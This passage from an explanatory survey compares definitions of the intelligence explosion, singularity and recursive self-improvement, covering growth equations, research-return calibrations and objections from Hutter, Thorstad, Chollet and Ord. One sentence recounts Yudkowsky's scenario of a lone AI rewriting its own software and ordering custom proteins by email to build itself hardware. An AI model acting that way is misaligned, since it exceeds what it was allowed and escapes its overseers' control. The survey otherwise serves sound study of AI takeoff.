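Yudkowsky did not count all runaway growth as an intelligence explosion. The economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy run by software copies of human brains and found that it would double every few months. Yudkowsky excluded this case because nobody in the model is smarter than a human, so the model cannot show what smarter designers would do.

Hutter made the distinction more precise by defining three terms. A "speed explosion" is a rapid increase in computing resources. An "intelligence explosion" is a rapid increase in intelligence far beyond human level. An "intelligence singularity" is infinite intelligence in finite time. To show that speed can increase without intelligence increasing, he imagined a virtual world of software people whose computers get faster. If everything in that world sped up equally, its inhabitants would notice only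 that the outside world seemed to slow down. Outsiders would see events inside speed up until they could no longer follow them, but nobody on either side would have become more intelligent.

If the minds sped up but their surroundings did not, each mind would have longer to think about each observation. Its decisions should improve, but probably only up to a point, because it would be thinking longer about the same facts. If the extra computing power were used to create more minds, the society might produce inventions faster without its individual members changing. Hutter left open whether such a society would count as more intelligent as a whole. An ant colony seems more intelligent than a single ant, but that doesn't show that a colony a million times larger would be more intelligent still.

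Hutter also asked whether intelligence has a ceiling. Noughts and crosses, for example, has a perfect strategy that extra intelligence can't improve on. Hutter and Shane Legg had earlier proposed a measure that averages an agent's success over all possible environments and gives a number between zero and one. AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer could run, gets the top score. If humans were already near the top of this scale, future machines would be faster and better informed than people but not incomprehensibly cleverer. Hutter doubts that humans are so close to the limit but says he can't rule it out.

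### Software, chips and factories

Good wrote of machines designing machines without saying which parts of a machine they would improve. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, separate three feedback loops. AI can write better AI software, it can design better chips, and together with robots it can build more chips. Because software research is entirely digital, they expect AI to take it over first and chip production last. Each type of explosion in their scheme adds one loop to the type before it:

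| Type | What AI must improve | Main delay | Extra room for growth before physical limits | Chance that progress keeps accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | About 3 months to train a new system | 13 factors of ten | About 50% |
| AI technology | Software and chip design | Many months to make a large stock of new chips | 6 more | About 75% |
| Full stack | Software, chip design and chip production | Years to build factories | 5 more, or 14 with all the sun's energy | About 90% |

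The room for growth is measured in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for how well the software uses it. Thirteen factors of ten would equal roughly four jumps the size of the one between the language models GPT-3 and GPT-4. The percentages are the paper's estimates, and they assume that AI has fully automated the work in question and that no law or war interferes.

The full-stack type goes beyond Good's argument. Mining ore and building factories are not intellectual activities, so a machine that surpassed every human intellect might still need people, or robots that did not yet exist, to make its successors' chips.

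The software type, in which better algorithms drive the explosion without more hardware, conflicts with Hutter's view. He thought an intelligence explosion "implausible" in a virtual world with fixed computing power, even if its algorithms improved. The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. If a new program gives the same answers as an old one with a thousandth of the computation, Davidson and colleagues record a large gain in effective compute, while Hutter would ask whether the new program is any more intelligent.

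The Forethought paper also defines an explosion less strictly than Good did. It sets no minimum speed, because any threshold would be arbitrary, and says in a footnote that an explosion need not keep accelerating. If replacing human researchers with AI made progress much faster once, and the pace then stayed constant, that would still count as an explosion.

### The definition of September 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the source of the warning that Stan reported, defines an intelligence explosion partly by its speed, as "a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress" that compresses years of advances into months or less. Besides Hinton and Bengio, its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Clark of Anthropic, and Tom Davidson, who led the Forethought work.

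They say that the intelligence explosion has not begun, because the productivity gains from automating AI research "have not yet reached the threshold", though they think newer systems are probably getting close. Less than two months earlier, Axios had written that if the heads of the AI companies were right, humanity might be entering the "opening stages" of an intelligence explosion. Clark signed the September paper and then told the IMF in October that the singularity had begun. His positions are consistent, because by "singularity" he meant that science in general was speeding up. But they put the singularity before the intelligence explosion, which many writers since Good have treated as its cause.

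Chan and colleagues' definition doesn't require a machine that surpasses people at everything. Superhuman AI is a likely result of their explosion, but it might be superhuman only in some fields. A growing workforce drives the explosion. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, a token being a word or a piece of one. AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that were allowed up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten in either direction, provided that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems. In Hutter's terms, this mostly means more and faster minds. Chan and colleagues concede that even a very large number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

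In one note, they admit that it is hard to say precisely what would count as an explosion in practice, and they leave this for future work. The difficulty is that nobody can observe how long the same advances "would otherwise" have taken. In another note, they say that a software explosion in their sense requires what the economist Tom Cunningham and his co-authors call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power for training.

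### What each definition names

The definitions differ partly because they describe different things. Some name a mechanism, some an outcome, and some a shape of growth, meaning how the pace of progress changes over time:

| Author | Names chiefly | What must happen | Change from Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Mechanism and outcome | An ultraintelligent machine designs better machines and leaves humans far behind | – |
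| Chalmers, 2010 | Mechanism and outcome | People or machines extend the method that produced human-level AI until they reach AI++ | Adds a route up from human level, and defeaters |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012 | Mechanism | Human-level AI becomes vastly superhuman | Adds the advantages of being software |
| Hutter, 2012 | Outcome | Intelligence rises rapidly, far beyond human level | Drops the mechanism and excludes mere speed |
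| Yudkowsky, 2013 | Mechanism | Thinking reinvested in better thinking brings large, quick returns | Turns the missing premise into a quantity |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2025 | Mechanism | A loop in which AI improves AI makes progress very fast | Adds chips and factories, drops the ultraintelligent machine |
| Cunningham, 2026 (self-sustaining acceleration) | Shape of growth | AI is enough to speed up AI progress without more outside inputs | Drops superhuman intelligence and sets no minimum speed |
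| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | Shape of growth | AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less | Adds a speed, makes superhuman AI a likely result |

Suppose automation makes AI progress ten times faster in a single year, and the pace then holds steady for a decade. Davidson and colleagues would call this an explosion. It also seems to fit the headline definition of Chan and colleagues, since a year's worth of progress would now take about five weeks. But progress is no longer accelerating, so their note on self-sustaining acceleration appears to rule this case out. Davidson co-wrote both papers, which came out eighteen months apart.

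Suppose instead that the pace of AI progress rises by one per cent a year with no additional people or computing power. This acceleration is self-sustaining, but the pace would take about seventy years to double, so it would not count as an explosion in either paper. In a third case, humans working without any help from AI build a single machine that far surpasses every human mind, then lock it away. This meets Good's starting condition, but his process never begins because the machine doesn't design a better one.

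### Objections to the scale and the starting point

Everitt and colleagues set out several objections by the computer scientist Toby Walsh. One is that a curve that shoots upwards on one scale of intelligence may be a straight line on another. Hutter gives the extreme example of a chess program whose skill climbs steadily from zero towards a perfect score of one. This progress is not explosive, but the score goes to infinity if one measures skill as 1/(1 − *I*), where *I* is the original score.

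This objection applies to any definition that depends on how fast intelligence grows. It also applies to Davidson and colleagues' odds of acceleration. They say that progress accelerates when each increment of capability arrives sooner than the last, so someone has to decide which increments are equal. The objection does not apply to Chan and colleagues' headline definition, which compares two lengths of time. If AI reaches by next June a level that it would otherwise have reached in 2035, the time saved is the same whatever scale is used to measure capability.

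Walsh also asked why the human level should be a special threshold. Good's argument partly answers this. Humans design today's machines, so it matters when machines become better designers than humans. Walsh argued too that faster computers need not become smarter. His example, like Vinge's, was a fast-thinking dog, which still couldn't beat a decent human at chess. Everitt and colleagues cite the reply that AI may also develop better ways of representing problems. They add that the possibility of copying a human brain into a computer weakens the objection further, presumably because the copy would start with a human's understanding. The dog example counts against a version of the argument in which only speed improves. It counts for less in an automated laboratory, where the researchers already understand the work and gain by doing more of it.

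### Diminishing returns

The most serious objections are to a premise Good left unstated, that intelligence can keep improving "without rapidly diminishing returns", as Luuk (2026) puts it in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that supporters of the hypothesis have not given nearly enough evidence that the intelligence of self-improving machines would grow at an accelerating rate for a long time. He points out that good ideas become harder to find, that a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part, and that physical resources are limited. He adds that large increases in computing power have often brought much smaller increases in what computers can do.

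El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes the complaint using recent data. He reports that spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while the annual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The exam is a poor measure for this purpose because gains must shrink as scores approach the maximum of 100. He also wrote that nobody had ever observed sustained self-improvement without human help. The September 2026 paper offers little evidence against that claim, although it cites AI systems that have since found better solutions to a research problem than human experts did.

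An intelligence explosion is possible even if each doubling of software quality takes more research effort than the last. Economists describe the returns to research by a number *r*, which is roughly how many times the quality of the software doubles when research effort doubles. If *r* is 1.4, keeping up a steady pace requires 1.64 times as much effort for each doubling of quality, since 2^(1/1.4) ≈ 1.64. If AI systems do all the research, and software of twice the quality supplies twice as much research labour on the same computers, then each doubling of quality also doubles the available effort. That is more than the 1.64 times needed, so the next doubling comes sooner. If *r* is 0.7, the effort needed rises 2.69 times, so progress slows down. A company that relied on human researchers would have to keep hiring to maintain a steady pace in both cases, and its costs would keep rising.

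The argument therefore depends on whether *r* is above one. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At the average of these estimates, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times faster after about seventeen months.

Those estimates are uncertain, and for two of the three areas the 90 per cent range extends below one, which would mean no acceleration. The data also come from years in which companies were buying far more computing power, and some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on that. If so, *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of computers, which is what a software explosion assumes. However, most of the estimates may be too low in another respect, because they leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training.

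Thorstad's case is strongest against versions that need growth to continue for a long time, such as Good's, in which machines leave human intelligence far behind, and Chalmers's, which ends with AI++. It is weaker against Chan and colleagues' 2026 definition. Software returns (*r*) could stay above one for a year and a half, make progress ten times faster and then collapse. That would still be an intelligence explosion by their definition, even if Thorstad were right about everything afterwards. But if ideas became harder to find so quickly that *r* was below one from the start, there would be no software explosion even by that definition.

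### Delays that intelligence cannot remove

Research also needs resources, such as computing power, that better researchers can't supply. Chan and colleagues report that if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that a software explosion is impossible, because researchers would run short of computing power. Nobody yet knows whether experiments must grow this way. Researchers can sometimes predict how a large system will behave from very small tests, but such tests may also miss what matters at full size. If computing power did run short, the types of explosion that include chips would still be possible, but they would take longer to start.

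Training time is another limit. Training a leading system can take three months or more, which allows at most four full generations a year, however clever the researchers are. They might avoid this limit by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training each one from scratch, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much progress that would allow.

Luuk argues that discoveries about the physical world depend on experiments that no amount of intelligence can speed up. If a drug's side effects take five years to appear, for example, a superintelligence can design a better drug but still has to wait five years or accept the risk. He allows that trial and error can go much faster in purely digital fields. These include AI software, so his objection largely doesn't apply to a software explosion. It does apply to the claim that the resulting machines would quickly develop new weapons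 or medicines.

### Intelligence and its environment

The AI researcher François Chollet objected to the view of intelligence behind Good's argument. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he argued that a mind is intelligent only in relation to a body, a set of surroundings and a culture. People owe most of their abilities to language, books, tools and institutions that other people made. A brain with twice the power would not necessarily achieve twice as much in the same circumstances, and no single human brain has ever designed a mind better than itself. In his view, civilisation designs AI, so a machine would have to surpass civilisation, not just one person, before it could set off an explosion.

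Everitt and colleagues use a definition of intelligence that is consistent with part of this. They define it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent always succeeds or fails in a particular environment, but we can still compare how well two agents do across many of them. Chollet could reply that nobody lives in an average of all environments. But a chimpanzee raised in a human household doesn't learn to read, which suggests that the mind matters a good deal even when the surroundings are the same.

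Chollet's objection applies to Good's lone machine and to Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a single AI rewrites its own software and then orders custom proteins by email to build itself better hardware. The objection is weaker against an explosion that starts inside a company, because millions of automated researchers would have the company's computers, data, code and records of failed experiments, and so a large part of the environment that Chollet thinks a mind needs. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, go further and reject the idea of one giant mind. They expect the next explosion to be plural and social, and to involve people as well as machines.

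Another of Chollet's arguments applies to all the versions. He wrote that science already improves itself, since each discovery provides tools for the next, yet scientific progress has stayed roughly steady while the number of scientists has grown enormously. This is another argument from diminishing returns, and it draws on the longest record available. Yudkowsky's point about brains is the best reply. Scientists have gained better instruments from science, but they have never been able to double their own number or ability within a few months by revising software.

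## Exponential, faster than exponential and infinite growth

Several definitions of an intelligence explosion specify a type of growth, and writers call at least three types explosive. Exponential growth is the mildest. Super-exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential. Growth with a finite-time singularity reaches infinity at a definite date, and only this sense of "singularity" keeps the word's mathematical meaning. People often treat the last two types as the same, partly because they are the same in the equation most models use.

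### The standard equation

If A is some measure of AI capability, the usual model of AI that improves AI is

dA/dt = k × A^r.

The left side is the speed at which capability rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r determines how much a rise in capability speeds up further progress. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, so growth is slower than exponential. It may still gather pace: when r is ½, A grows with the square of time. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, and the curve becomes infinite at a date that depends on the starting level A₀:

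t* = 1 / [(r − 1) × k × A₀^(r − 1)].

Suppose that A starts at 1, k is 0.5 a year and r is 2. Then t* is 1/0.5, or two years. Capability reaches 2 after 12 months, 4 after 18 and 8 after 21, and it passes every finite level before month 24. If r were 1 instead, capability would reach only about 2.7 in those two years.

Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date may still take a long time to get there. In the same example, it would take twenty years with an r of 1.1 and two hundred years with an r of 1.01. Conversely, progress can be alarmingly fast without any change in the shape of the curve. Ord points out that if AI simply made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the human pace.

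The case for an r above 1 comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In his model, the speed of discovery depends on the number of researchers raised to a power λ and on the existing stock of ideas raised to a power 1 − β. Researchers duplicate one another's work, so λ is at most 1. They find the easiest ideas first, so β is positive. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on the stock of ideas is 1 − β, which is below 1, and growth is slower than exponential. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, research labour rises in proportion to the software's efficiency, and the exponent becomes 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, automation raises the exponent from 0.6 to 1.2.

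Economists also use r for the returns to research, which determined whether a software explosion was possible in the previous section. In Jones's notation this is λ/β, or 1.5 in this example. It differs from the exponent, but both exceed 1 whenever λ is greater than β. In the earlier calculation, where each doubling took 76 per cent as long as the one before, capability would become infinite after about nineteen months if nothing interrupted the process. That is less than two months after progress had become ten times faster.

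Ord doubts that anyone who works on these models expects this to happen. They expect the equation to fit for a while and then fail, as it did for human population. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the past million years the population's growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to its size, which corresponds to an r of 2. But the growth rate has fallen since the 1960s, although the equation implies that it should have kept rising toward infinity.

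### Acceleration that never reaches infinity

The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, in a 2019 chapter on AI and economic growth, distinguished two kinds of "growth explosion". In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite in finite time. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, by Trammell and Korinek, uses the same distinction. Aghion and colleagues noted that people who give a date for the singularity differ over which type they mean, and they assigned Kurzweil to Type I and Vinge to Type II. Kurzweil insisted that growth rates would stay finite, which supports his assignment. Vinge's is less well supported, because his argument needs a mind that people cannot predict, which could exist without any quantity becoming infinite.

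The standard equation leaves no room for Type I, since every r above 1 leads to infinity. In August 2026 Ord showed that this follows from the choice to raise A to a power, and that other formulas behave differently. His main example is

dA/dt = k × A × log A.

Here the percentage growth rate of A is k × log A, which rises without limit as A rises, so A overtakes every exponential. The percentage growth rate of A is also the rate at which log A rises, so log A rises in proportion to itself and therefore grows exponentially. An exponential is finite at every date, so A is too. For example, if A starts at 2 and its logarithm doubles every year, A is 4 after one year, 16 after two, 256 after three, 65,536 after four and more than four billion after five.

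This formula could describe a research community in which A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A, because colleagues learn a little from one another. Total progress is then proportional to A × log A. Ord concedes that few formulas fall into this gap. Squaring the logarithm makes growth reach infinity in finite time, and a little duplicated work could push growth below exponential. He later found that Kurzweil had preferred the same formula in 2003, because Kurzweil could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

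### Two sequences of doublings

Doubling times make the difference easier to follow. Suppose AI had two possible histories. In the first, capability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on, with the nth doubling taking 12/n months. In the second, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so capability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, 3, 1.5 and so on. Both histories are super-exponential because their doubling times shrink towards zero.

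The halving sequence reaches infinity at 24 months. Each doubling takes half of the time remaining before that date, so infinitely many doublings fit before it. This is the earlier example with r = 2.

The 12/n sequence never reaches infinity. Its third and fourth doublings take 7 months together, the next four take 7.6 months, and the next eight take about 8. Each later group has twice as many doublings as the one before and takes more than six months, so there is no date by which all the doublings are over. This is Ord's A log A growth in a slightly different form, because the doubling time falls in inverse proportion to the number of doublings so far.

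| Doublings completed | Capability (start = 1) | Months taken, 12/n sequence | Months taken, halving sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 22 | 21 |
| 4 | 16 | 25 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 27.4 | 23.25 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 35.1 | 23.98 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 43.2 | 24, less about a minute |

The two histories are identical for the first eighteen months. At month 21, capability is 8 in the halving history and about 6.7 in the other, if growth is steady within each doubling. AI benchmarks are imprecise enough to hide a gap of that size. By month 24, capability is infinite in the halving history and about 13 in the other.

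More careful measurement would be of limited help, because whether a curve becomes infinite depends on its entire future. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. Someone who knew only the standard equation would infer that the measure was going to become infinite, but it never would if the pattern continued. Ord accepts that rising growth rates are some evidence for a singularity, but they cannot confirm one or rule it out unless the form of the equation is already known.

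Capability in the 12/n history never becomes infinite, but it still multiplies by more than the number of atoms in the observable universe in a little over six years. Some physical limit would have stopped both processes long before then. In practice, the two histories differ in how long people have to react, since twenty doublings take nineteen months longer in the 12/n history.

### Generation time

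These equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. Each step takes one pass through the feedback loop, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. He shows that a fixed generation time rules out infinite growth, no matter how large each improvement is.

Suppose each generation takes three months and increases capability by the square of its current value. Starting from 2, capability goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and reaches 3,263,442 after a year. Under the continuous version of this rule, capability would have become infinite after a month and a half. In the stepwise version it never does, because only finitely many generations have passed by any date and each has added a finite amount. Yet the doubling time, calculated from each generation's gain, falls from about eight weeks to about eight days over the year and keeps falling towards zero. An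 observer who tracked only doubling times could easily mistake this for the approach to a singularity.

To reach infinity in a finite period, the generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into that period. Generations lasting a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on fit into one year, but generations lasting a half, a third, a quarter of a year and so on do not fit into any finite period. If the generations do fit, the size of each improvement hardly matters, and adding one point per generation is enough to reach infinity.

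The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a process of this kind in 1985. Computers had been doubling in speed every two years or so. If AI programs took over designing computers, each doubling in speed would halve the time needed for the next. The doublings would take two years, then one, then half a year, and so on, and computing speed would be infinite after four years.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and finding a better way to train a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but if the model itself stays the same, it will probably run out of improvements quickly.

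If generation times stop falling and each generation still raises capability by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential. Ord therefore sketches an explosion in phases. Progress starts as an exponential driven by human researchers, then its growth rate rises as AI takes over the research and generations get shorter. It then becomes a much faster exponential and finally levels off at some limit. The middle stretch would look super-exponential to people living through it, but it would not meet the strict definition because the curve does not eventually overtake every exponential.

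### What the curve measures

The shape of a curve also depends on the scale, as Walsh objected, so the same machines can produce curves of different shapes. In the earlier example, A goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The base-2 logarithm of A goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, which is ordinary exponential growth. Taking logarithms again gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is a straight line.

Nobody knows the right scale for measuring intelligence. Even in chess, where strength is easy to measure, it is unclear which scale to use. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating. But Elo is a logarithmic scale based on the odds of winning, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds.

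Whether a curve reaches infinity depends less on the choice of scale than the rest of its shape does. If A becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm. But a quantity that becomes infinite on one scale can stay finite on a scale with a maximum, as happened with Hutter's chess program. When a system stops making mistakes, the average time it works before making one becomes infinite, but its reliability only reaches 100 per cent. Ord observes that METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete has the same weakness. A system with an infinite result would be perfectly reliable on the kind of tasks METR tests, but might still be unable to learn from experience.

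Most of the recent economic models avoid having to measure intelligence by letting A stand for efficiency, the amount of AI labour that a given stock of computers can supply. Ord objects that these models describe an "efficiency explosion", or more exactly a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion, because the researchers become more numerous but not more able. He accepts the models as a lower bound on what might happen, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. There is still no accepted equation for the process Good described, in which each machine is more intelligent than the last. Even with unlimited efficiency, AI might remain worse than people in fields where no clear test shows whether an answer is good.

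### Self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to replace the loose vocabulary with four defined terms:

- A feedback loop has its usual meaning. AI has had such loops for a long time, as most technologies have.
- R&D automatability means that AI can make technological improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers, at the same cost. Companies might go on employing people anyway, because of regulation or slow adoption.
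- Self-sustaining acceleration, the term that Chan and colleagues borrowed, means that AI progress speeds up without growth in outside inputs.
- An intelligence explosion occurs when AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

A system can have any of the first three without the next. For example, AI could match human researchers, but progress could still slow if good ideas became scarce quickly enough.

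"Acceleration" has a technical sense here. It means that the percentage growth rate rises as the technology improves. Exponential growth doesn't qualify, although a car whose speed doubled every second would certainly be accelerating in the ordinary sense. With outside inputs held fixed, the terms sort the growth curves as follows:

| dA/dt | Shape | Aghion and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
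|---|---|---|---|
| k × √A | Slower than exponential | No explosion | Progress fizzles out |
| k × A | Exponential | No explosion | No acceleration |
| k × A × log A | Super-exponential, always finite | Type I explosion | Self-sustaining acceleration |
| k × A² | Infinite at a definite date | Type II explosion | Self-sustaining acceleration and intelligence explosion |

Cunningham's intelligence explosion is what Hutter called an intelligence singularity. It is far harder to achieve than the one Chan and colleagues defined in the same month, which requires only that AI compress years of progress into months. If Ord is right about generation times, Cunningham's kind will probably never happen, while Chan's could happen soon. Someone who read only the two definitions might think the papers made opposite forecasts.

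The term "self-sustaining acceleration" is also ambiguous, because it depends on which inputs count as coming from outside. In the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues, computing power is an outside input, so growth that depends on buying more chips is not self-sustaining. In an extended version, those purchases are part of the loop, because better AI earns the money to buy more chips, which are then used to make better AI. A company that finances its data centres from AI revenue could therefore meet the condition in the extended model but not in the basic one.

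The condition uses elasticities. An elasticity of 2 means a 1 per cent rise in an input raises the output by 2 per cent. In the basic model, better algorithms affect the speed of further algorithmic progress by two routes. Past discoveries directly make new ones easier or harder to find. Better algorithms also make AI more capable, so it does more research. The elasticity of this second route is the product of the elasticities of its two steps, and the total is the sum of the two routes' elasticities. Suppose the direct route contributes 0.4, capability responds to algorithms with an elasticity of 0.5, and research responds to capability with an elasticity of 1.6. The second route then contributes 0.8, and the total is 1.2.

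Acceleration is self-sustaining when the total elasticity is above 1. In the standard equation the total elasticity is r, so a value above 1 also means that growth becomes infinite in finite time. In Ord's A log A equation the total is always above 1, but growth never becomes infinite in finite time. A total above 1 therefore shows that growth is accelerating, but not that it will explode in the paper's sense.

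### The calibration: 9 per cent against 15

To see whether AI meets the condition today, Cunningham and colleagues rewrote it as three numbers whose product must exceed 1. The first is the return to research. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency had been tripling each year while research inputs also tripled, which gives a return of about 1. The second is how much capability rises as algorithms improve. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The index rises by about 6.5 points when computing power, or its equivalent in better algorithms, grows by a factor of 2.7. The third is the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on the index. Given the first two numbers, it must be above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, for the product to exceed 1.

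The paper estimates the actual figure at about 9 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. The paper concludes that AI progress is not yet accelerating under its own power but might do so in the near future.

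The 9 per cent figure is uncertain. It is based on what employees said about their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The score also comes from one model and the survey from the documentation of another, Claude Mythos Preview. Finally, the figure is an average over a period in which the benefit of each extra point was probably rising, so the latest points may have been worth more than 9 per cent even if the average was lower.

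The 15 per cent threshold is no more certain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. One of the estimates listed in the paper is that overall efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to roughly 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. Another estimate, for the initial training of the largest models, is 2.5 times a year, which raises the threshold to about 18 per cent. The threshold would also rise if research inputs had grown faster than the paper assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calibration is useful for identifying what to measure, but it cannot show whether AI is above or below the threshold.

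Even a correct estimate above the line might not last, since elasticities change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of its own development that are easy to test and then has to wait for the rest. Software that already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, for example, can only double its efficiency once more. METR saw something similar, though only in one run on one problem, when it paid for AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while human researchers kept finding more.

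## Recursive self-improvement: how much of the work the AI must do

Cunningham and colleagues use "recursive self-improvement" in their paper's title, but it is not one of the four terms they defined. Naam wrote in his September 2026 essay that people use it in many senses. A single program that rewrites itself to become smarter would count. Many writers would also include a company whose engineers use this year's model to help build next year's. News that recursive self-improvement has begun could therefore be trivial or alarming, depending on what the "self" is and how much of the work people still do.

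### Seed AI and improving at improving

In 2001, Yudkowsky called the lone program a "seed AI". It could start with modest abilities if it could improve its own ability to improve. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) credits him with making this ability the condition that distinguishes recursive self-improvement from merely getting better at a task.

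Suppose a chess program learns from its own games and gains 50 rating points a month. It is improving at chess, but its learning method stays the same. If it also rewrites its learning method, and gains 50 points in the first month, 60 in the second and 72 in the third, it is getting better at improving. The gains alone may not show this, because improving at chess gets harder as a player gets stronger. A program with an ever better learning method might still gain only 50 points a month.

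Roman Yampolskiy used this distinction in a 2015 classification that Zhang and colleagues adopt. The lowest level is self-modification, as when a computer virus alters its own code to avoid detection without getting better at anything. In "weak" recursive self-improvement, a system gets better at its task but its method of improvement stays the same. An example is neural architecture search, in which a program tries many designs for a neural network and keeps the best. The search procedure itself does not improve, and the returns diminish. In "strong" recursive self-improvement, the method improves too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level.

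The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest design for such a system, the Gödel machine. It may rewrite any part of its code, including the part that does the rewriting, but only after proving that the change is beneficial. Engineers have abandoned the proofs and test the changes instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites the code around a language model, but it still relies on benchmarks and criteria that people designed.

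According to Zhang and colleagues, most loops of this kind soon level off. In Self-Refine, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers, and the gains run out after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, a model often fails to identify which revisions are improvements, and some revisions make the answer worse. Training each model on the output of the last causes a separate problem, because the data lose variety with every generation.

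### What the "self" is

These results are evidence against a model being able to improve itself alone. They are weaker evidence against the process that AI companies now call recursive self-improvement, in which engineers, computers and existing models together produce a new model. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes that process as a feedback loop between AI systems and AI research. It counts as "self-improvement" because AI systems help make new AI systems, even if no program edits itself.

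Whether a system meets Zhang and colleagues' criterion depends on what counts as its "self." They argue that to modify itself completely, a system must be able to recover and change an adequate description of its own workings. For a bare language model, that description has to cover its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. They find no evidence that current models have such access to themselves. But a company can read and change its models' parameters, so if the self is the company together with its models, it has always met this condition.

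The structural reading is broad enough to cover chip makers' decades-long use of computers to design better computers, though nobody thinks of those computers as seed AIs. Zhang and colleagues call recursive self-improvement the mechanism, the intelligence explosion the process and the singularity the end state, but a loop as mild as the chip makers' need not lead to an explosion or a singularity. Anyone who uses the structural reading therefore has to say how much the AI contributes.

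### From any contribution to all of it

Ord uses the term for any loop in which AI contributes to making better AI. Genewein and colleagues use it nearly as broadly. They expect the effects to be largest if AI research becomes fully automatic, but they say recursive improvement can take many forms, such as AI selecting or writing the training data for the next generation of models. They think this is plausibly happening already. Few people would deny that recursive self-improvement in this broad sense exists, so the interesting question is how strong it is.

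A somewhat narrower use requires AI to assist researchers in their work. Altman's "larval version" of recursive self-improvement fits this use. So does the definition that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave in a September 2026 essay: "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The word "growing" makes recursive self-improvement a matter of degree, with no point at which it starts.

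One could also reserve the term for the stage at which AI does most of the work, but whether AI has reached that stage depends on how one measures work. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code a day to the company's software as they had in 2021–2024. If people still wrote as much code themselves as before, AI would be writing seven-eighths of the total. But METR (2026) pointed out in July that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. METR used several standard economic models to estimate the increase in research from the increase in code. In the Cobb-Douglas model, output is the product of the different kinds of work, each raised to the power of its share. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, eight times as much code multiplies research output by the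 square root of eight, or about 2.8. In all of METR's models, research output more than doubled, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

AI might therefore do most of the coding but a much smaller part of the research. Its share might be even smaller if one counted decisions about what to study.

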